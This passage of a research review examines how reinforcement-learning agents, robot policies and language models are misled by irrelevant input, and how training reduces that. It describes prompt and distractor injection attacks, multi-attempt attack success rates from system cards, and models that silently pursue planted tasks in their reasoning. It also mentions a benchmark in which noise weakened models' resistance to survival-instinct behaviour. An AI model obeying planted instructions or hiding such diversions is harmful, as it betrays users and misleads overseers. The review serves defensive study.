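The most recent OpenAI and Google models in DistractionIF, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, and frontier models have improved a lot since. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, covers models released since September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% with a very high reasoning setting and 94.9% with a low one, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 91.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the setting made almost no difference (96.8% and 96.1%). More reasoning seems to make these models slightly more reliable, but a reliability score does not measure how much a distractor lowers their performance.

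*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested somewhat less powerful models on reasoning about networks of facts hidden in long texts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 41% and 50% whatever kind of filler surrounded the facts. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest when the filler was essays (88%) and lowest when it was computer code (72%), but no difference between any two kinds of filler was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

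Large new models can still be highly distractible before they are trained as assistants. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts base model with 80 billion parameters. Its developers asked it factual questions with and without documents that did not contain the answer, and the documents cut its scores by 30–40%. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. The test may exaggerate the problem, because each prompt began with four solved examples whose documents did support the answers. Those examples set a pattern of finding the answer in the documents.

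## Does reward teach an agent that sees pixels what to ignore?

Reinforcement learning from images leaves much less room for disagreement about what an agent should ignore than there is about which comments in a document a language model should act on. The agent is trained to maximize a numerical reward, so anything in the image that affects neither the reward nor the events leading to it is irrelevant by definition. Experimenters can add irrelevant details to the image without changing the task.

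Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, divide whatever produces the image into a relevant state *s* and noise *ξ*. If the agent takes action *a*, the two parts change separately:

*P*(*s*′, *ξ*′ | *s*, *ξ*, *a*) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *P*(*ξ*′ | *ξ*)

The reward depends only on the state *s* and the action *a*, not on *ξ*. For a simulated cheetah that earns reward by running fast, *s* would be the position and speed of its body, and *ξ* could be the current frame of a video playing behind it.

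Adeli and Zelinsky's network learned from reward to look for microwaves, which suggests that an agent that sees pixels could learn to ignore the video. But they built the network's early layers from one that could already recognise objects, so it did not have to learn everything from reward.

### The Distracting Control Suite

In the best-known early test, *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) made three kinds of visual change to six simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole or making a cheetah run. They altered the colours of objects, replaced the background with real videos, and moved and tilted the camera, but kept the physics the same.

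The strength of the colour and camera changes is set on a scale from 0 to 1. The easy level uses a strength of 0.1 and four videos, and the medium level uses a strength of 0.2 and eight videos. Distractions can stay fixed during an attempt or change from frame to frame. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 for two standard algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, after 500,000 steps of training with the distractions present.

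| Algorithm | No distractions | Easy, fixed | Easy, moving | Medium, fixed | Medium, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

Both algorithms trained on randomly cropped images. Without the cropping, SAC scored only 265 even with no distractions. At the medium level with moving distractions, the agents barely did better than an agent whose camera faced away from the scene.

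The distractions also did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. With fixed, easy distractions, QT-Opt kept 88% of its score under camera changes, 92% under colour changes and 60% under new backgrounds. Multiplying these gives about 49%, but QT-Opt kept only 39% with all three at once.

The benchmark measures more than distraction. Of its three changes, only the background video is clearly a distractor. An agent can ignore the video, but it has to account for a tilted camera to work out where the body is.

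Changing only the background caused less trouble in later experiments by Luo and colleagues, who trained agents for about two million steps. SAC, which learns from reward alone, did almost as well with greyscale videos as with a plain background. It did worse with random noise in every background pixel than with any of the videos, although a person would probably find a moving car more eye-catching than noise. The agents were trained and tested on the same kind of background, so the result shows that reward can teach an agent to ignore a familiar distractor.

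### Why reconstructing the image goes wrong

Many agents also learn a world model, a network that compresses each frame into a short code and predicts how the code will change after an action. The agent can then practise inside the model. Reward alone is a weak signal for learning a good code, so the widely used Dreamer method also trains the model to reconstruct the frame from the code. The reconstruction loss sums the errors of all the pixels, whatever they depict.

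Suppose a frame has 10,000 pixels, with the agent's body filling 5% of them and a moving background filling the rest. Suppose also that the average squared error per pixel is 0.04 in a region the code leaves out and 0.01 in a region it captures.

| What the code captures | Error on the body | Error on the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Body only | 5 | 380 | 385 |
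| Background only | 20 | 95 | 115 |

Capturing the background lowers the loss by 285, 19 times as much as capturing the body does. If the code has room for only one of them, training will favour the background. The model also learns to predict the reward, but the reward is a single number in a loss that also covers 10,000 pixels. A still background causes much less trouble because the network can memorise it once and leave it out of the code.

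The background's contrast matters as well as its area. Doubling the contrast would quadruple the error from leaving the background out of the code, so training would push the model harder to encode it. This resembles the salience account, since large, high-contrast things get space in the code whatever the task. But it happens during training, and only because the reconstruction loss counts errors at every pixel.

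*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dreamer failed on all six control tasks tested when driving videos replaced the background.

### The noisy television

In some tasks the reward is so rare that an agent needs another reason to explore. One option is a curiosity reward, which the agent gets for reaching situations it predicts badly. This works in a maze, but fails if the maze contains a television showing random channels, because the agent can't predict them and keeps getting rewarded for watching.

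Suppose a new room gives a prediction error of 8 on the first visit, and the error halves on each later visit. The television gives an error of 5 every time, because nobody can predict a random channel. After ten visits, the room has given a total reward of about 16 and the television 50, so the agent gets more reward by staying in front of the television.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this thought experiment by adding a television to a maze, with an action that changed the channel, and confirmed that randomness can be a problem for curious agents. The television need not be bright or large to cause this problem. The fault lies in the reward, which the television strongly affects despite being irrelevant to the maze.

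An old remedy is to reward the agent for reductions in its prediction error, an idea that *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to the early 1990s. The agent then receives rewards of 4, 2 and 1 on successive visits to the room, and none for watching the television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a version of this idea, and found that a rival method designed to resist noise favoured random images for about 400 steps before it stopped rewarding them.

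An agent can also waste time on noise without failing its task much more often. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a noisy television lowered the success rate by about 8% for an agent trained to reach a given goal and by 11% for one rewarded for novelty, but the second agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television.

### Bisimulation

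Instead of reconstructing pixels, an agent can learn to treat two frames as similar when they lead to similar rewards. The bisimulation distance between situations *s* and *t* is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = |*r*(*s*) − *r*(*t*)| + *γW*(*P*(*s*), *P*(*t*))

where *r* is the immediate reward, *P* gives the probabilities of what happens next, and *γ* is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later differences. *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one set of outcomes into the other. It uses *d* itself to measure how far apart outcomes are.

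Suppose *γ* is 0.9, a standing body earns 1 at every step, and a fallen body can't get up and earns 0. The distance between them satisfies *d* = 1 + 0.9*d*, so it is 10. Two frames of the standing body with different videos behind it have equal rewards, so *d* = 0.9*d* and the distance is 0. A body that earns nothing now but will be standing at the next step is 0.9 × 10 = 9 away from the fallen one. The distance therefore depends on what happens next but not on the video.

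Deep bisimulation for control (DBC) trains a network on an approximation of this distance:

1. It takes two frames from the agent's experience and turns each into a code.
2. It adds the difference between their rewards to *γ* times the distance between the predicted next codes.
3. It adjusts the network so that the distance between the two codes matches this sum.

The exact distance filters out noise perfectly, but practical versions lose that guarantee, partly because they depend on how the agent currently behaves. If the agent already reacts to the video, two frames with different videos lead to different futures, so the distance between them is no longer 0. Rare rewards are another problem, because an agent that has never earned any reward would find a distance of 0 between all situations, including a standing body and a fallen one.

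Luo and colleagues compared five methods of this type with simpler ones, and DBC consistently did worst. On a walking task with noise added to numerical readings instead of images, DBC scored 24 and SAC scored 635. Rescaling the codes (layer normalisation) raised DBC's score to 343. Another of the five methods, RAP, did best on most of the image tasks, so the idea can work.

To find out whether the distance itself helps, Luo and colleagues measured how well each network filtered out noise:

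*DF* = (*N* − *P*) / (*N* + *P*)

*P* is the average distance between codes for the same relevant state with different noise, and *N* is the average distance between codes for randomly chosen observations. If *P* is 1 and *N* is 4, the score is 0.6, and a perfect filter scores 1. Networks trained only on the bisimulation distance filtered out some noise, but less than networks trained only to predict their own next code. Much of the success of these methods may therefore come from the prediction task usually trained alongside the distance.

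### Reconstructing only the relevant parts

Kim and colleagues kept Dreamer's reconstruction but used a mask to blank out everything irrelevant in the image that the model has to reproduce. In the earlier example, a blank background is trivial to reproduce, so the model can improve only by capturing the body. The agent still receives the full image and needs the mask only during training.

With perfect masks from the simulator, the agents generally did about as well as Dreamer without distractions. Where no simulator can supply a mask, Kim and colleagues adapted an existing image-segmentation model using one to ten labelled examples. Its masks sometimes cut off part of the body, so they also trained the world model to predict the mask. If the world model marked a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model did not, they left that pixel out of the loss. With a single labelled example, this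 raised the score on the cheetah task from 486 to 619.

The method also learned a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, which none of the four earlier methods in the comparison solved. A mask shows the model what is relevant even before the agent has received any reward.

However, the mask has to select the right parts of the image. The perfect mask for the cheetah contained only its body, and an agent using it did worse than Dreamer without distractions, probably because the ground also matters for running. One labelled example was too few for a task with very small targets. In many video games, it is hard to say in advance which parts of the screen matter.

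### Separating what the agent controls

A mask based on appearance helps little when the distractor looks exactly like the agent. *AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested this case by showing a second body that matched the agent's, such as another cheetah, replaying recorded movements. An agent can identify its own body only by checking which one responds to its actions.

AD3 does this in three stages:

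1. One network receives two successive frames and the agent's action, and infers an "implicit action" that accounts for the remaining change. The network has to express it in a very small code, so it can't simply copy the second frame.
2. Two world models reconstruct the frames together. The agent's action drives one, which also predicts the reward, and the implicit action drives the other.
3. The agent learns its behaviour only in the model driven by its own actions.

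The table compares AD3 with DBC, Dreamer and two methods that also try to separate relevant from irrelevant parts, TIA and Denoised MDP.

| Method | Cheetah, video | Cheetah, look-alike | Walker, video | Walker, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | 45 | 96 | 50 | 63 |
| Dreamer | 151 | 540 | 205 | 330 |
| TIA | 432 | 474 | 293 | 264 |
| Denoised MDP | 215 | 521 | 117 | 157 |
| AD3 | 658 | 653 | 308 | 435 |

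Dreamer did much better with the look-alike than with the video. This fits the pixel example, because a second body fills little of the frame and the code may have room for both bodies.

The implicit action seems essential. When Wang and colleagues gave both models the agent's own action, the models swapped roles, and the one meant to represent what was relevant depicted the look-alike instead. When they gave the distractor's model no action, the other model kept nearly everything.

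AD3's advantage was small on some tasks, and results varied widely between its four training runs. On a hopping task it scored only 57 with the video and 99 with the look-alike, though both scores still beat the other methods. With both distractors at once, it needed a million steps to reach 642 on the cheetah task.

Whether an agent can control something is also an imperfect guide to whether it is relevant. A driver can't control a traffic light but has to obey it, and the approaching obstacles in Zhang and Cao's arena mattered although the agent did not move them. An agent can likewise control something irrelevant, such as the noisy television when it has a remote control. The television then captures even those curious agents that measure prediction error only on things their actions can affect.

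### Robot policies in clutter

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually make these models by training a vision-language model to imitate demonstrations. The instruction determines what is relevant, so a mug can be the target in one task and a distractor in the next.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that vision-language-action models tended to ignore the instruction completely, and that modest changes, such as a new camera angle, could cut success from 95% to below 30%. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025), two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, often reached for the closest object instead of the one named in the instruction, such as a carrot instead of a knife. This may be because the closest object looks larger and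 stands out, or because the models learned a habit that worked in their demonstrations.

*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 simulated scenes with up to 12 irrelevant objects. Success fell from 74% to 48% for the model CogACT, from 71% to 47% for π0 and from 59% to 24% for SpatialVLA. The robots sometimes grasped the wrong object, such as a screwdriver instead of a spoon. But across the three models, they also bumped into irrelevant objects in 68–87% of scenes, and some objects partly hid the target, so distraction explains only part of the drop.

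Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared two versions of the robot model OpenVLA, one trained on 16,000 demonstrations and the other trained by reward for grasping the right object and placing it correctly. The reward-trained version coped better with unfamiliar objects and starting positions, but the two did about equally well on unfamiliar tables, textures and image noise. Liu and colleagues suspect that neither kind of training makes a model robust to visual changes beyond those it has seen. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the field, with the clearest gains from reward in understanding instructions and carrying out movements.

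Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, tested most directly whether reward is enough. They trained robots to put an object on a plate while other objects lay nearby. One group learned from reward alone, using an algorithm called PPO. The other received the same reward and two additional training signals:

*L* = *L*(PPO) + *α* · *D*(original, cleaned) − *β* · min(*c*, *D*(original, moved))

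*D* measures how much the robot's choice of action differs between two versions of a scene. The robot should act the same in the cleaned version, where only the distractors and background have changed, but differently in the moved version, where the target is somewhere else. The cap *c* keeps the last term from growing without limit.

The table shows success rates in cluttered scenes, where half of the irrelevant objects were new to the robot, and the average success rate across four kinds of unfamiliar scene.

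| Model | Clutter, reward only | Clutter, with both signals | Average, reward only | Average, with both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.9% | 82.4% | 77.9% | 87.0% |
| π0.5 | 36.5% | 50.2% | 46.3% | 62.9% |

For π0.5, the signal to ignore irrelevant changes produced nearly all of the improvement in cluttered scenes, where it alone raised success to 50.0%. It also raised success under unfamiliar lighting from 28.5% to 44.6%, although Peng and colleagues never varied the lighting in the paired scenes. These results come from simulation, where exact masks are available.

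Other researchers remove the distractors before the robot has to deal with them. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) edits them out of the camera image, which raised success in dense clutter from 43.0% to 77.5% without further training. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a pretrained vision-language model to locate the named object, and its location maps still worked when new distractors appeared.

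### Is reward enough?

Reward defines what is relevant, but an agent learns this only from the situations it meets. For example, a robot might train in scenes where the can it should pick up is always the closest object. "Pick up the can" and "pick up the closest object" then earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the right rule. The two rules lead to different actions only when another object, such as a mug, is closer than the can.

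More varied training can separate such rules. When Rasouli and colleagues added demonstrations with distractors, a real robot's success in clutter rose from 47% to 65%. The robot learned from demonstrations, not reward, but varied scenes should help reward training for the same reason. However, the scenes have to cover enough kinds of distractor, and the agent has to earn reward often enough to learn from them.

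Reward alone can therefore teach an agent to ignore some familiar distractors, as SAC's results with video backgrounds show, but it doesn't reliably prepare the agent for new ones. The more robust agents had another source of information about what was relevant, such as a mask, a pair of scenes that require the same action, or a pretrained model that could already find the named object. That information can also be wrong, as the missing ground under the cheetah shows.

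## Can resistance to distraction be trained into language models?

Robots trained in cluttered scenes cope better with clutter, but mainly with the kinds they were trained on. Language models may have the same limitation, and people also deliberately write text to get around their training.

If a developer trains the booking agent on airline pages with hotel pop-ups until it reliably closes them, it should also close hotel pop-ups on pages it has never seen. It may or may not ignore other kinds of distractor, such as the paragraph about Rome. Resisting an attacker who watches the agent and keeps rewriting a planted instruction is harder still. Most training studies test only whether a model learns to ignore the kinds of distractor it was trained on.

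### Practice with controlled distractors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC, a set of school mathematics problems in which they control every distractor. A program generates each problem as a network of quantities, some of which lead to the answer while the rest are distractors. In a simple example, an arts campus has three supermarkets, a science park has one more than that, and the question is how many the science park has. The distractor is a sentence about the markets on an engineering campus.

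Irrelevant quantities make even large models less accurate. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 26% to 2%.

Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They compared five training sets that differed in the number of distractors. The table shows how often the trained models got every step right on new problems of similar length.

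| Distractors in training | Test without distractors | Test with distractors | Distraction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 46 points |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 3 points |
| A moderate number | 69.4% | 65.8% | 4 points |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 4 points |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 73.2% | 5 points |

Any amount of training with distractors removed most of the drop in performance that distractors cause. Training with few distractors reduced this drop about as much as training with many, but it made the model 15 points worse at ordinary problems.

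Most of the improvement came from better selection. On problems with distractors, the model trained without them used exactly the right quantities 41% of the time, compared with 75% for the model trained on the mixture.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety, because training on problems with many distractors worked better than training on a mixture. But the mixture varied only the number of distractors per problem. Every distractor was an unneeded quantity in a sentence built from the same set of templates, so we can't tell from this experiment whether practice with different kinds would help.

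The same is true of the tests that Yang and colleagues call out-of-distribution, which used longer problems of 16 to 22 steps. When these problems contained distractors, the model trained on many distractors got 19% right, the model trained on none got 13%, and the model trained on few only 7%. The best model's score rose to 24% when it proposed several options for each step and a second network, trained to recognise irrelevant quantities and bad arithmetic, scored them.

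### When every document is relevant

Training can also make a model more easily distracted. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* traces its model's trouble with irrelevant documents to the data used to train it for long inputs. The developers had generated questions that the model could always answer from the documents it received. This raised its scores on standard tests with long inputs, but also made the model rely too heavily on the documents.

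The drops in accuracy, 30–40% before training with irrelevant context and 10% after it, are relative. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly from memory would fall to 36–42% without that training and to 54% with it.

On the original training data, a model could do equally well by always taking the answer from the documents or by using them only when they helped. Only examples with useless documents distinguish these rules. Similarly, only a scene where another object is closer than the can shows whether an agent is picking up the can or whatever is closest. But the new training examples were much like the test, so the result covers only distractors similar to those seen in training.

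### Eleven tasks with noise added

*Lost in the Noise* covers a wider range of tasks with NoisyBench, a benchmark that combines 11 existing datasets. Three involve answering questions from retrieved documents, three test reasoning, and two test tool use in customer service. The other three concern alignment and test for social bias and signs of self-awareness or a survival instinct.

Each of the 2,766 questions comes in four versions. One has no added text, one adds a random document, and one adds a random conversation between a user and a chatbot. The last adds a hard negative, a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives average scores for five of the seven models.

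| Model | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the seven models, lost at most 38%. The abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, but that figure comes from a small model in the last row that was never close to the state of the art.

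The averaging method also makes the drops look larger. The scores are harmonic means, which a single very low result pulls down sharply, and the small model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average over the same 11 datasets, the drops would still be large, but the small model's would be about 45% instead of 80%, and Gemini's would be 29% instead of 38%.

*Lost in the Noise* also argues that random text can undo a model's alignment. The survival-instinct test supports this claim better than the social-bias test, which the paper cites as evidence. In the survival-instinct test, a random chat lowered Gemini's score from 84.4% to 53.7%. In the social-bias test, Gemini fell from 94% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 33.7%, but the paper's table shows that those drops occurred with hard negatives. Random documents and chats lowered the two models' scores only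 to between 84% and 90%.

Tools such as retrievers and calculators raised scores on the clean questions and lowered them on the noisy ones. *Lost in the Noise* suggests that agents rely on what their tools return, and that an early mistake caused by a distractor affects later steps.

### Paying for the evidence as well as the answer

*Lost in the Noise* tests several remedies on three open models. Prompts with instructions for searching the supplied text made little difference in most cases. Automatically rewriting or reorganising the context did not help much either. The language models that did the rewriting had to process the same noise, and they sometimes removed information needed for the task.

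Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, lowered the average score by 23–41% in eight of nine comparisons. *Lost in the Noise* attributes the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. That explanation fits the results for Qwen3-30B, whose score on competition mathematics with hard negatives fell from 55% to 31%. Yang and colleagues' model needed to solve only one narrow type of problem, so forgetting other abilities would not have lowered its scores.

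Reinforcement learning did better. The simplest version uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. The study's own method adds a rationale-aware reward (RARE). The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A second model compares this with a known reference and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

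To see what the outcome reward misses, suppose someone asks the booking agent which terminal the 9:40 flight leaves from. The timetable gives Terminal 1, and another paragraph advertises a new lounge in Terminal 2. If the two rewards count equally, four possible responses earn the following:

| Response | Outcome reward only | With RARE |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the timetable and answers "Terminal 1" | 1 | 2 |
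| Quotes the lounge advertisement but guesses "Terminal 1" | 1 | 1 |
| Quotes the timetable but answers "Terminal 2" by mistake | 0 | 1 |
| Quotes the lounge advertisement and answers "Terminal 2" | 0 | 0 |

The outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer based on the timetable. It also gives a model that finds the right evidence but then makes a mistake the same score as one misled by the advertisement. RARE directly rewards the model for selecting the right evidence.

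The next table shows the average scores with hard negatives. The training data contained the same three kinds of distractor as NoisyBench, but from different sources.

| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
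| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE improved each model by about two points more than the outcome reward alone. The outcome reward produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models, so the abstract is too harsh in listing outcome rewards among the failures. In the largest model, the outcome reward alone produced almost no improvement.

During training with RARE, the share of responses with distracted reasoning fell while the outcome reward rose, which supports the idea that the model was learning to select better evidence. But *Lost in the Noise* reports that RARE also improves performance on questions without noise, so some of the gain on noisy questions probably comes from general improvement.

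RARE also requires someone to identify the helpful information in advance. If they include only what is needed to answer the question, the model earns no reward for mentioning a fraud warning. Training with RARE might therefore make a model more likely to leave out important things it was not asked about, as models with narrow tasks already do. NoisyBench cannot detect this because it excludes any added text that would have been useful.

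### Longer reasoning about similar distractors

*Lost in the Noise* found that more reasoning tended to go with worse answers, although reasoning might be expected to help a model ignore irrelevant text. The study sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar the distractor was in meaning to the question. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more.

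Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so input length does not explain the extra reasoning. The models apparently spent it on distractors that looked potentially useful. Adding more hard negatives, up to ten per question, also made the models less certain of the words they were writing.

This fits the goal account, since similar distractors look more like what the model needs. It does not show that a model would do better if it stopped earlier. If confusion lengthens the reasoning, stopping early might only remove the model's chance to recover.

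### Distractors that change with the model

A fixed set of training distractors becomes less useful once a model has learned to ignore them. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, had a model write new ones for itself throughout training. The same network plays two roles, an adversary that writes misleading hints and a reasoner that solves mathematics problems:

1. The reasoner attempts a problem eight times without a hint.
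2. The adversary writes two hints that sound plausible but lead towards a wrong approach.
3. The reasoner attempts the problem eight more times with each hint.
4. Training rewards the reasoner for correct answers, and rewards the adversary for each hint by how much it lowered the reasoner's success rate.

If *p*(*q*) is the success rate on problem *q* without a hint and *p*(*q*, *h*) is the rate with hint *h*, the adversary's reward is

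*R* = *p*(*q*) − *p*(*q*, *h*)

The adversary's reward is the distraction cost for a single problem, which is the reasoner's success rate without the hint minus its success rate with it. If the reasoner succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and two of eight with it, the reward is 0.625. If the reasoner succeeds only once in eight attempts without the hint, the reward is at most 0.125, even when the hint makes every attempt fail. The adversary therefore gains most by misleading the reasoner on problems the reasoner can normally solve.

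In the main results, on ordinary problems without hints, Qwen3-4B's average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.8% to 58.0%, compared with 52.1% and 53.7% for two standard methods with the same training budget. A model trained on fixed hints from Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, did worse than one whose hints kept changing. When Zhang and colleagues gave a standard method 24 attempts per problem without hints, it still did worse on a 2025 competition after 40 hours of training, so the extra attempts do not explain the gain either.

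They also tested whether resistance carried over to distractors that the adversary had not written. These are the losses that irrelevant text caused on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | After Seirênes |
|---|---|---|
| GSMIR (school mathematics) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU-Perturb (general knowledge) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA-Perturb (science) | 19.03 | 16.21 |
| Average | 10.46 | 8.06 |

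The average loss fell by about a quarter. This is the best evidence among these studies that practice with one kind of distractor helps with others, but the benefit was uneven. School mathematics, the subject closest to the training problems, showed no improvement, although the loss there was small to begin with.

Three methods that train models with helpful hints produced average losses between 10.5 and 11.2, slightly higher than the original model's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that helpful hints may teach a model to rely on whatever it receives. The differences are small, but the explanation is consistent with the Alice model's results after training on documents that always contained the answer.

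The adversary adapts only while the model is training, but someone who attacks the finished model can keep searching for new attacks. Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4–5 points, so even a small model can learn to mislead much stronger ones.

### Training against planted instructions

An attacker may want the model to do something other than the user's task, not just to do that task badly. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in prompts, with instructions to solve them. On a test of general knowledge, this lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 99% to 85–90%, depending on the type of puzzle. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 89% to below 1% with every type. Simple arithmetic often distracted the models as much as competition mathematics did.

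Zhang and colleagues then trained four smaller models on prompts containing such puzzles. They collected responses from several stronger models, kept about 5,100 good ones for fine-tuning, and added 1,500 pairs of a good and a distracted response to teach the models to prefer the good one. On the general-knowledge test with planted puzzles, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from under 5% to 57.8%. Its accuracy without the puzzles had been 84%, so training recovered about two thirds of the loss.

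Nearly all of this improvement came from fine-tuning on good responses, which alone raised the score to 55.8%. The preference pairs alone had almost no effect. Despite its poor results on NoisyBench, fine-tuning can evidently build resistance when the examples are good and the test resembles them.

The gains also depended on the model and the task. A distilled Llama model improved from 30% to 39% on the same knowledge test but got slightly worse at judging which of two answers was better. Zhang and colleagues used the same types of planted puzzle in training and testing, so their results show resistance only to familiar kinds of attack.

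The study also suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may make models easier to distract. According to the text, this training made a version of the OLMo 2 model more accurate without distractors and less accurate with them, but the accompanying table shows the opposite. Though the table's column labels may be swapped, the claim is unreliable until someone resolves the discrepancy.

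Checking only final answers can miss distraction in a model's reasoning. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, the model worked on the planted task in its reasoning but did not mention it in its answer. The share was 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reward based only on the answer would not penalize this distraction when the answer was right.

### Attackers who get many attempts

A fixed test set measures resistance to existing attacks. Real attackers can see what fails and try something else, which is why many defences failed when Shi, Lin and colleagues tested them on Gemini.

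AI companies now publish success rates for such attacks on their models. The rates reflect training and other safeguards together, and they vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

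If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The observed rate after 200 attempts was much lower, so some situations must be far harder to attack than others. An average rate may therefore be inaccurate for both the safe and the dangerous uses of an agent.

Attacks on coding agents still sometimes succeed. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive coding attacks on Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The risk also depends on the number of attempts, and the tests allowed 200 per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance per attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

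Readers of that card disagree about whether resistance improved overall. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, got the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* counts injection among the areas where the model and its safeguards got worse. Both can be right, since Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 scored between two predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use.

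TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar split by setting. GPT-5.6 seldom failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. The booking agent is in the more vulnerable setting because it reads pages that strangers wrote.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Claude Fable 5.2, notes that the card also has a section on injection into agents. The rates above are for earlier models, so they are only a rough guide to Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

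Companies also train models directly against attacks that their own testers discover. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI found a new class of attacks on its browser agent, trained a new model against them and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI still warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon. An attacker can still succeed by finding a single weakness that the testers missed.

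### Do harmless and hostile distractors train the same skill?

If practice with irrelevant facts also made models harder to hijack, developers could improve security with cheap, harmless data. None of the training studies described here tests this. Su and colleagues used stray remarks for both training and testing, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues used planted puzzles for both. Seirênes comes closest to mixing the two kinds of distraction, since its hints are designed to mislead the model, but they don't include instructions to abandon the user's problem.

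Training an agent to resist one kind of distractor should help somewhat with others, because an agent that firmly grasps what its task requires has less reason to act on either an advertisement or an attacker's command. But Ma and colleagues' training helped with chat messages and hardly at all with pop-ups, so a defence against one kind of distractor may not work on another.

An experiment could settle the question by training four copies of the same model on the same tasks. The first copy would see no distractors, the second only harmless ones, the third only planted instructions, and the fourth an equal mixture of both. The distractors should have the same length and position in each set, and every copy should see the same number of examples. Otherwise, a difference between the copies might come from the amount of practice or the length of the input.

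The experimenters would then test every copy on harmless distractors and on injections, both of kinds not used in training. They should also test the copies on the tasks without distractors, since a model can become harder to distract by becoming less capable overall. Some pages should contain genuine warnings, such as the browser's notice that the airline's site is fraudulent.

The results would depend on what the training had taught:

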